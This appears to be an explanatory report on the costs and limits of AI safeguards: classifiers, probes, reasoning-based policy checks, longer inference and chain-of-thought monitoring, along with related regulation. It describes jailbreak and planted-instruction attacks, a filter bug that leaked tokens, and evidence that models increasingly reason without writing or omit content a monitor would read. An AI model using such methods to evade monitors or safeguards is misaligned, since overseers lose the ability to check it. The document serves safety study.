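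Counting FLOP also understates how much probes slow a system. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a probe on Beam, a Reflection AI model with 23 billion active parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it should add less than 0.002 per cent to Beam's arithmetic. When it shared four chips with Beam and served 64 users at once, the system produced 4.8 per cent less text. Giving the probe its own fifth chip cut the loss to 0.6 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract, but this took a quarter more hardware, so output per chip fell by about a fifth. Much of the slowdown comes from moving data and scheduling work, which FLOP counts leave out.

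Probes also need maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on how one version of a model represents information. After another round of safety training, the developer therefore has to recheck the probe and perhaps retrain it. A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this problem.

### OpenAI's 16 per cent

For some products, OpenAI uses a more compute-intensive check called Safety Reasoner. This model receives a written policy and the content to judge, and reasons in writing about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Because the policy is part of the prompt, staff can change a rule faster than they could retrain a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some recent launches, safety reasoning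 took up to 16 per cent of total compute.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out all the content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. The classifiers must miss very little, since Safety Reasoner doesn't review what they let through. They select by topic, while Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm, so a biology student's homework question might reach OpenAI's second stage but not Anthropic's. This probably makes OpenAI's approach more expensive, though OpenAI doesn't say what share of content reaches Safety Reasoner.

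Anthropic's 1 per cent and OpenAI's 16 per cent are not directly comparable. The 1 per cent covers one set of classifiers for text about weapons, and Anthropic runs other safeguards too. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner handles several kinds of harm and also checks images and videos while Sora 2 is generating them. It writes out its reasoning, which takes far more compute per check than a classifier needs to produce a score. OpenAI says that it often launches a product with strict policies and generous compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. The 16 per cent is the highest figure from such launches.

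The percentages also use different baselines. Anthropic's figure is the extra compute relative to serving Claude Opus 4.0. OpenAI gives a share of "total compute" without defining the total. If the total includes everything used to run the product, including the safety reasoning, OpenAI's 16 per cent equals an overhead of 16/84, or about 19 per cent.

The range still matters for budgeting. Serving the example model for 450 days uses as much compute as its training run, which cost about $9 million. If chips are as efficient at serving as at training, a filter with an overhead of 1 per cent would cost $90,000 over that period, one with 19 per cent would cost $1.7 million, and Anthropic's earlier system, with 23.7 per cent, would cost $2.1 million. Even the $90,000 filter would cost hundreds of times as much as the largest of Anthropic's fine-tuning runs against blackmail would on the same model.

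OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that, like Safety Reasoner, reasons directly from a policy. Such a model is most useful when a risk is new and there are few examples to train on.

### Delays and interrupted answers

A check can run before the user sees each piece of text, which adds a delay, or alongside the answer, which may let some harmful text out first. Alfano and colleagues held back every token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the main model's chips, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few people would notice the extra wait in a chat, but the delays would add up for an agent that calls the model hundreds of times. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the answer and steps in if it finds something unsafe.

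*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes with or without making the model wait. An operator who makes the model wait must also decide whether the software should stop the answer or let it continue unchecked if the probe is too slow or crashes. Neither choice suits everyone. Waiting causes more delay on busy services because they process many users' requests together in a batch, and a pause for one request can hold up all the others.

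Checking each token as it appears may still stop a harmful answer too late. In 117 of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the answer already contained harmful information when Anthropic's first-generation output classifier cut it off. Software bugs can do more damage than a weak classifier. During the attacks on the prototype, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic discovered that a bug was letting through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

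### Who gets refused by mistake

Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can refuse mostly harmless ones. Suppose the example service handles 100 million exchanges a day and 1,000 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of exchanges, like Anthropic's newest system, refuses 50,000 a day. Even if it catches all 1,000 attempts, 98 per cent of the exchanges it refuses are harmless.

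False refusals also affect some users more than others. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers caused more false refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and its later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In Google's tests, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the security questions. Chemists and security staff are therefore much more likely than other customers to find the product unreliable, although the overall refusal rate barely reflects this.

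A developer can reduce false refusals by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter then misses more harmful content. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93 per cent of harmful passages when its threshold was chosen to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a difficult test set, and 65 per cent when the limit was 1 per cent. False alarms were rarer in ordinary work, where the probe flagged 0.56 per cent of harmless coding sessions at the 5 per cent setting.

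### Privacy, and harms without a rule

A filter has to process everything that users write, including medical questions and company secrets. It can do this without keeping a record if the software scores the text and then deletes it. Users lose more privacy when a company stores their conversations for later review or uses them to improve the filter. Khatri's software hides the text of prompts by default when it sends its findings to another system, which limits how much text is stored for review.

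The second is harder to avoid, because real conversations make good training data. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless examples from contractors instead of customers. Google used some user traffic after removing personal information. More than half of the conversations used to train the probe for Beam came from real use, but it still did worse on real conversations than on artificial ones. At the stricter setting, it detected 92 per cent of harmful sessions the researchers had generated and 73 per cent of those from real use. A company that refuses to train on its customers' conversations may have to accept a weaker filter.

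Finally, a filter screens only for the harms its makers have defined. For example, to keep false refusals down, researchers trained Anthropic's 2025 classifier for chemical weapons to let through everything outside its subject, including requests about ransomware, counterfeit money and planning a school shooting. Claude's safety training or another filter had to stop those requests. The probe for Beam likewise applies one fixed policy on cyber misuse, and its makers say that extending the method to biological weapons would take new data and a new policy. Safety Reasoner makes it much easier to add a rule, but someone still has to notice the harm first. A filter for weapons or hacking would not have flagged ChatGPT's answers when it began flattering its users in April 2025.

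## Does more reasoning at inference make a model safer?

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reads a written policy and reasons about whether another text breaks it. A main model can do much the same for its own answers if the developer trains it to. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to do this. The method uses training compute to teach the model the rules and inference compute to let it reason about them.

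### Teaching a model the rules

Earlier methods, such as training on human feedback, used written safety rules only to label or score examples. The model never read the rules and had to infer them. It also had to answer at once, with no chance to think through a borderline request. Deliberative alignment deals with both problems in four steps:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
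2. Software adds the relevant rules to each of a set of prompts. A reasoning model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A scoring model that also has the rules filters out poor examples.
3. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

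Nobody has to write or label answers by hand. Deleting the rules also saves inference compute. Adding 5,000 tokens of rules to every 1,000-token exchange would multiply the example model's compute by six, although a host can avoid much of the increase by storing the results for text that never changes.

In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. The company reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 differed from those models in many other ways.

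Other researchers soon tried the idea on open models. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a dataset of about 1,000 examples, with rules for eight categories of harm adapted from several companies' published policies. Fine-tuning on it improved safety scores by an average of 40 per cent and lowered reasoning scores by about 1 per cent. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training the example model on the dataset would cost about 60 cents.

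The training is less reliable than these results suggest. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers took eight answers to each prompt, more than half were safe in many of the failed cases, so the model could often have given a safe answer to the same prompt.

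Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers and kept the one whose internal activations differed most from those of the original model, before safety training, because unsafe answers tended to produce activations closer to the original's. Successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the benchmark. Average scores also fell, by 7.6 per cent in mathematics and 11.4 per cent in general knowledge, though the researchers describe the loss of ability as minimal. Writing the answers takes at least eight times as much compute, and the original model must also process each one at least part of the way. The filters are a better use of compute, since this method reduces successful attacks by only about a third.

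### When longer reasoning helps

A developer can also have the model write one longer chain of thought. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied the amount of reasoning requested and the attacker's effort, and did not train the models against the attacks.

Many of their tests used arithmetic because it makes success easy to judge. Each prompt contained a problem and a passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of wrong answers. In others, an automated attacker made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally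 fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. Longer reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks and against instructions that the researchers planted in web pages.

The test with human attackers gives a better idea of how much protection a product might gain. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

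| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do, but a determined person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon. The top three levels performed almost identically against prompts found elsewhere, though 80 prompts per level were too few to detect a small difference.

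More reasoning did little when the rule itself was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker a harmful topic and let it ask anything that might draw out relevant information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this more to the test than to the model, since the attacker often removed the harmful intent and the model gave information that OpenAI's policy allowed. But many real misuse cases are hard because the information has both good and bad uses, and a model can't determine what to refuse by reasoning about a policy that doesn't specify it.

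Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though a host can watch for unusually short reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult prompts may cause both long reasoning and failure.

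### When longer reasoning hurts

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model was about to stop reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the software made the model answer.

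The results for final answers resembled OpenAI's. With longer reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75 per cent of planted instructions, up from about 35 per cent, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80 per cent of the time, up from about 60 per cent. The prompt in both tests contained a clear rule. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests.

Wu and colleagues then judged the reasoning text instead of the answer, and the trend reversed. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases with no trace of the planted instruction fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. On harmful requests, models' scores fell by 20 to 40 per cent. The researchers explain that if each token has at least a probability p of containing something harmful, the chance that harmful content appears somewhere in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 10,000, that is 1 per cent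 for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. In practice the risk per token won't be so constant, since a model that has decided to refuse probably becomes less likely to write something harmful.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Repeating a planted instruction in the reasoning does no harm if the model decides to ignore it, but writing out a password or a dangerous recipe does harm if the attacker can read the reasoning, whatever the final answer. Hosts often hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it. Hiding it also doesn't fully protect against harm when a model can use tools while it reasons, because the model may take a harmful action before it answers.

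The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Longer reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule in its final answer, does little when the rule is vague, and produces more text in which something can go wrong. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, another 2025 paper, reports that extra inference compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacks resemble its training data. On this account, safety training and longer reasoning work better together than either does alone, and even light fine-tuning on attacks makes extra inference compute more effective. This fits the results for the o-series, which had gone through deliberative alignment. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues included models with extra safety training and still found no clear gain on harmful requests.

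Longer reasoning can make models less accurate even when nobody is attacking them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) demonstrates this on tasks built to produce the effect, so its results don't show that the effect is common. They do mean that a deployer cannot assume that increasing a model's reasoning setting will make it safer.

Using longer reasoning to improve safety would also take a lot of compute. Raising the example model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens would add about 3.2×10^15 FLOP per request, increasing the compute for a 1,000-token exchange by roughly 1,600 per cent. At 100 million requests a day, the extra compute would exceed that of the whole training run in about four weeks. Not all of it should be attributed to safety, since longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too. But a company that wants only to stop misuse would do better to start with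 a filter that adds 1 per cent to inference compute.

### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

The stronger safety argument for written reasoning may be that others can read it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought may reveal that a model plans to cheat on a task, or that it reached a correct answer by cheating.

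OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In some, researchers gave the model a hint and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to predict whether the model had exploited a flaw in a coding task. The main score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

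Monitors that read the model's reasoning did far better in almost every setting than those that saw only its actions and answers, and they did better when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI then trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of 100, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A plausible reason is that a larger model does more computation inside its layers for each token, so less of its reasoning has to be written out.

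OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute this choice requires and the small loss of ability that may remain. Suppose that the example model writes 1,000 tokens per request, and that a model with 25 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens to do as well (a ratio invented for illustration). The smaller model uses a quarter as much compute per token but 2.5 times as much per request. Training it on the same data would take 6.75×10^24 fewer FLOP, which also affects where it falls relative to training-compute thresholds. At 100 million requests a day, the extra inference would use up that saving in 225 days. Users might also wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account, and the monitor would have ten times as much text to read.

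The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

A host can use less compute by asking the model a follow-up question only when an exchange looks suspicious. OpenAI found that such questions, for example whether the model had done anything suspicious, gave the monitor more information. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, since its replies alone revealed less. A follow-up of 500 tokens on 5 per cent of 1,000-token exchanges would add about 2.5 per cent to the main model's compute if the host kept the earlier text in memory.

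### Why there is less to read

All this depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, calls the opportunity to monitor that reasoning "fragile" in its subtitle. Early measurements were reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs. In March 2026, it reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, and got worse the longer they reasoned. A model that can't control its reasoning would presumably find it hard to hide anything there.

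OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, warned of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card also reported lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths, so spending more on longer outputs from Astra would not by itself restore what the monitor had lost. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company did not intend this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

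AISI measured one cause by giving models mathematics problems to solve without written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. The best model tested earlier had managed about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. These times are how long a person would need, and the model itself may need only seconds. They matter because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

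Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do it in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

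Ordinary progress is part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pre-training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The second finding seems to conflict with the company's March report, in which control declined with more post-training, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. The researchers say both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

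If they are right, the monitorability tax will rise. A developer that wants readable reasoning may have to pay for more tokens and also give up more ability by choosing a smaller or older model. Activation probes are a partial alternative because they don't need the model to write anything, but developers have mostly trained them to detect specific kinds of misuse by users, which is a different task from detecting a model's own hidden intentions. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

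## Who pays, the developer or the deployer?

Safety training is paid for once, while a filter costs money on every query, so which costs more depends on how much people use the model. The two cost the same when the number of queries equals the cost of the training divided by the filter's cost per query.

### The break-even point

Let F be the compute that safety training takes, and let o be the safeguard's overhead, written as a fraction. Serving a token takes 2 × parameters FLOP, so the safeguard adds o × 2 × parameters FLOP to each token. It has used as much compute as the safety training when the model has processed this many tokens:

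tokens = F ÷ (o × 2 × parameters)

Suppose that safety training takes 1 per cent of the example model's training compute, or 9×10^22 FLOP. With the 23.7 per cent overhead of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, the break-even point is about 1.9 trillion tokens. With the newer system's overhead of roughly 1 per cent, it is 45 trillion. A service that handles 100 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens a day would reach the first point in 19 days and the second in 450.

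The model's size makes no difference here. If F is a share s of the training compute, then F = s × 6 × parameters × training tokens, and the parameters cancel:

tokens = 3 × training tokens × s ÷ o

When the share and the overhead are equal, this is the same three-to-one ratio at which serving a dense model has used as much compute as training it did.

The result is much more sensitive to F. A value of 1 per cent is probably too high, because Heim and Koessler estimated that figure for all fine-tuning. Training the example model on Anthropic's largest dataset against blackmail would take only 2.1×10^20 FLOP. At the same traffic, a filter with 1 per cent overhead would use that much in about a day, and one with 23.7 per cent overhead in about an hour.

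The choice also depends on whose tokens are counted. An airline whose chatbot handles 10,000 exchanges a day would need more than 500 years to reach even 1.9 trillion tokens. If the airline had to pay for either the safety training or the filter, it would choose the filter. The developer spreads the cost of training over all its current and future customers, so it can reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

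Labour changes the answer more than any of these factors. One per cent of the example model's training run costs about $90,000. A large set of human comparisons, at a dollar each, might add $1.4 million, raising the cost of safety training about seventeenfold. A filter with 23.7 per cent overhead would then take about 10 months to cost as much, and one with 1 per cent overhead would take about 20 years. Filters also need staff to write their rules, test them with attacks and answer complaints, and nobody has published a total for either safety training or filtering.

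The sum also treats every FLOP as equally expensive. Chips that sit idle while users type do less work per hour than chips on a training run. The probe for Beam also slowed its system far more than its FLOP count would lead one to expect, so users had to wait longer.

Most importantly, the two kinds of spending provide different protection. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that got past safety training, and nothing suggests that spending the classifiers' budget on more safety training would have had the same effect. Safety training can cover harms that aren't in any filter's rules. A developer can use the break-even point to plan a budget, but not to decide which protection it needs.

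### Three ways to host a model

When the developer hosts its own model, it pays for the built-in safeguards first and recovers the money through its prices. At the rental price used for the training run, serving a million 1,000-token exchanges on the example model costs about $200 in compute. A filter adds $2 at 1 per cent overhead and $47 at 23.7 per cent. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, rents out Devstral 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At the prices its *Amazon Bedrock* service listed in August 2026, a million exchanges with 500-token prompts and 500-token answers would cost $1,200. The $47 filter would add 4 per cent to a price like that. If rival developers have similar overheads, customers probably end up paying for them. A developer that alone has such overheads must charge more than its rivals or accept a lower margin.

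The deployer can skip the extra safeguards but not these built-in ones, which run on the developer's computers before the answer reaches the deployer. OpenAI, for example, offers deployers a free moderation model that labels harmful text and images. OpenAI pays for the computing, but the deployer has to build the model into its product and decide what to do when something is flagged. OpenAI limits users on its free tier to 5,000 requests a day, which would cover half of the airline's traffic, and raises the limit as a customer spends more.

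A cloud company that hosts other developers' models can sell safety separately. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others, along with a set of optional filters called Guardrails. Customers pay only for the filters they use. According to AWS, a customer applies a guardrail by referring to it when calling the model. A deployer that leaves out the reference gets no guardrail and pays nothing for one. The developer can still keep some control. For instance, Amazon's customers must get approval from Anthropic before they can use Claude Mythos 5. This vetting adds nothing to the cost of a token, and the deployer can't switch it off.

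Amazon charges for text filters by the text unit, which is up to 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 per cent cut in the price of content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 units, which implies an earlier price of $0.75. The price was still $0.15 in August 2026, although a newer interface offered content filters for $0.07 and prompt-attack detection separately for $0.08. Microsoft also charges by units of 1,000 characters, with 5,000 units free each month. Google charges by the token for *Model Armor*, which is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 per million after that.

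A deployer can also rent a safeguard model and write its own policy for it. OpenAI has published the weights of two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Their cost depends on how much they write while reasoning. According to OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, customers of the hosted-model marketplace were sending the smaller model 308 million tokens a day in April 2026 and getting back about 44 million tokens of reasoning and verdicts, or 14 for every 100 sent.

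The table compares the cost of checking a million exchanges, each with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, at about four characters per token. For the safeguard models, it assumes a 1,000-token policy and the ratio of output to input on OpenRouter.

| Safeguard | Cost per million exchanges | Can the deployer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own filter on the example model, 1% overhead | $2 (compute only) | No |
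| Developer's own filter on the example model, 23.7% overhead | $47 (compute only) | No |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Free | Yes |
| Google's Model Armor | $100 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rented from Amazon | About $200 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rented from Amazon | About $470 | Yes |
| Amazon's content filters | $280 or $600, depending on the interface | Yes |

The first two rows are compute costs, while the others are retail prices, which also have to cover staff, idle machines and profit. The products also check for different things, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value. But profit margins can't explain the 300 to 1 gap between Amazon's standard filter and a developer's 1 per cent filter. The developer's system reuses computation that the main model has already done, which isn't possible for a filter that has to work with any model.

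In the third arrangement, the deployer downloads open weights and runs them itself. It gets the safety training free with the weights but has to arrange everything else. The larger safeguard model fits on a single H100 chip and has a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Renting that chip at $1.80 an hour costs $43 a day, whether or not anyone uses the chatbot. Paying Amazon by the token for the same model would be cheaper below about 92,000 exchanges a day, so the airline, with its 10,000, would do better to pay by the token. The deployer could also use a cloud company's filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) says that customers can apply Guardrails to models they host themselves. But many companies run their own models to keep their users' text in-house, which an outside filter would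 prevent.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can read the model's activations, unlike a customer who rents one, so it could run a probe at almost no cost. But it would first have to collect thousands of labelled examples and train the probe, which is hard to justify for one airline chatbot. The developer could publish a trained probe along with the weights, but the deployer could still ignore it.

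### Why a deployer might not bother

A filter costs a small deployer very little. Even at Amazon's price of $600 per million exchanges, the airline would pay $6 a day. Paying an engineer to set up the filter costs more, and losing a single customer to a false refusal probably does too.

At large volumes, the price of the filter matters, especially for cheap models. A million exchanges on GPT-5.6 Sol cost $19,250 through Amazon, so adding the $600 filter raises the bill by 3 per cent. The increase is 50 per cent for Devstral 2 and 155 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, which costs $386 in Amazon's Sydney region. A deployer that chose an open-weight model to save money therefore has the strongest financial reason to leave the filter out, and if it runs the weights itself, there is no developer's filter as a backup.

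Deployers will usually pay for protection against harm to themselves. Google recommends Model Armor to marketing teams to avoid inaccurate, offensive or off-brand text. The airline has a similar interest in keeping its chatbot from insulting passengers or giving away their personal data. It has much less interest in stopping a stranger from using the chatbot to plan a cyberattack on someone else, because the victim is unlikely to trace the attack to the airline. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality, and it is the usual argument for compulsory safeguards.

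There is little public evidence on how many deployers buy safeguards voluntarily. At OpenRouter's listed prices, one day's traffic for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was worth about $36, if reasoning counts as output. Hugging Face showed about 5,600 downloads of the larger version in a month. Both numbers are small, but they exclude free services and the filters that cloud companies sell, which most deployers may well use instead.

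### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

If deployers underinvest in safety, a legislator might simply set a minimum for them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this can go wrong. Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one market. In the simplest version, a product's safety is a single number, and the game has four steps:

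1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to a level a, which costs it a².
4. The specialist raises safety further, from a to b, which costs it (b − a)².

The finished product earns revenue of b, so customers pay more for a safer one. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

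With an equal split, the developer's profit is b/2 − a² and the specialist's is b/2 − (b − a)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist pays 0.49², or 0.2401, and receives 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit, which is still better than walking away. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

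The fall in this example is small, but other minimums can cause larger ones. With an equal split, the developer gains by doing nothing whenever the minimum is above 0.375, because half of it then exceeds 0.1875. A minimum under 0.375 would change nothing, but a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, nearly a quarter below the level with no rule.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, there is a minimum that backfires. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer's share is larger. When the two companies bargained over the split in the 0.49 example, the developer got 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist made no profit. The effect also appeared in numerical tests on nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety.

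A minimum above 0.50 can't backfire, since the specialist has to exceed the unregulated level to meet it, but it can shift the cost onto the specialist. If the regulator requires 0.60 from the specialist alone and the split is equal, the developer contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from walking away. The specialist pays for the rest and makes no profit.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the finished product 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both gain because each had been investing too little. A company bears the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so neither will add more unless it is sure the other will too, which a legal minimum ensures. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own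 industry.

These results apply to real products only as far as their assumptions hold, and several are doubtful. One assumption is that safety is a single quantity and the specialist can replace whatever the developer leaves out. A deployer can't do that with a filter if the model deceives its users in ways nobody has defined. Another is that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, which excludes anyone who fine-tunes a model to accept harmful requests. The results also depend on everyone obeying the rules and being able to measure safety exactly.

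The costs in the game are also one-off investments, so it leaves out recurring costs such as running a filter. It leaves out rival developers that a specialist could switch to if its supplier cut corners, and people outside the market who might be harmed. The game doesn't apply to an open-weight developer that earns no share of its users' revenue.

The result therefore proves that backfiring is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The mechanism is plausible, because a developer that knows its customers must run filters by law has less reason to spend on adversarial training. But most developers sell to customers in many countries and industries, and a weak rule in one of those markets is unlikely to make a developer neglect the weights they all use. The danger is greater if many countries adopt the same weak rule.

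### Should duties reach the people who modify a model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses the same choice as a practical legal question. It focuses on downstream modifiers, the people and companies, from hobbyists to multinationals, that fine-tune another organisation's model or build an agent around it.

One argument for regulating modifiers directly is that they can cheaply remove a developer's safety training, and sometimes weaken it by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. They can also make a model more capable. Research cited by Williams and colleagues found that most of the techniques studied, such as teaching a model to use tools, improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning for this purpose typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

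No developer can foresee all the ways others will modify its model. If the law binds only the developer, a regulator who discovers a dangerous modified model may have no power over whoever modified it. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself. Placing duties directly on modifiers would close these gaps and make clear to well-meaning ones what they must do. Even a simple duty to register would help regulators learn who is modifying models and how.

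The strongest argument against regulating those who modify or deploy models is how many of them there are. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could inspect them all. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, so the rules could strengthen the large developers they were meant to restrain. Many modifiers also lack the information or access to find a fault, let alone correct it, especially if they can reach the model only through the developer's interface. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, though they point out that such a link is hard to prove.

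A legislator could instead make the developer responsible for what others might do when they modify its model. The developer could test how the model behaves after fine-tuning, vet customers, monitor their training data and refuse very large fine-tuning runs. Several developers already do some of this. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small and works well for hosted models, but it works badly for open-weight models because a developer can't monitor or refuse fine-tuning once people have downloaded the weights. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or keep customers' conversations longer.

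Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both groups and placing duties on developers in any country that regulates them. Regulators should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to add duties for a small group of modifiers. Under the tentative proposal, this group would include only those who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable. They would have to register, then show either that the change was safe or that they had dealt with the risk.

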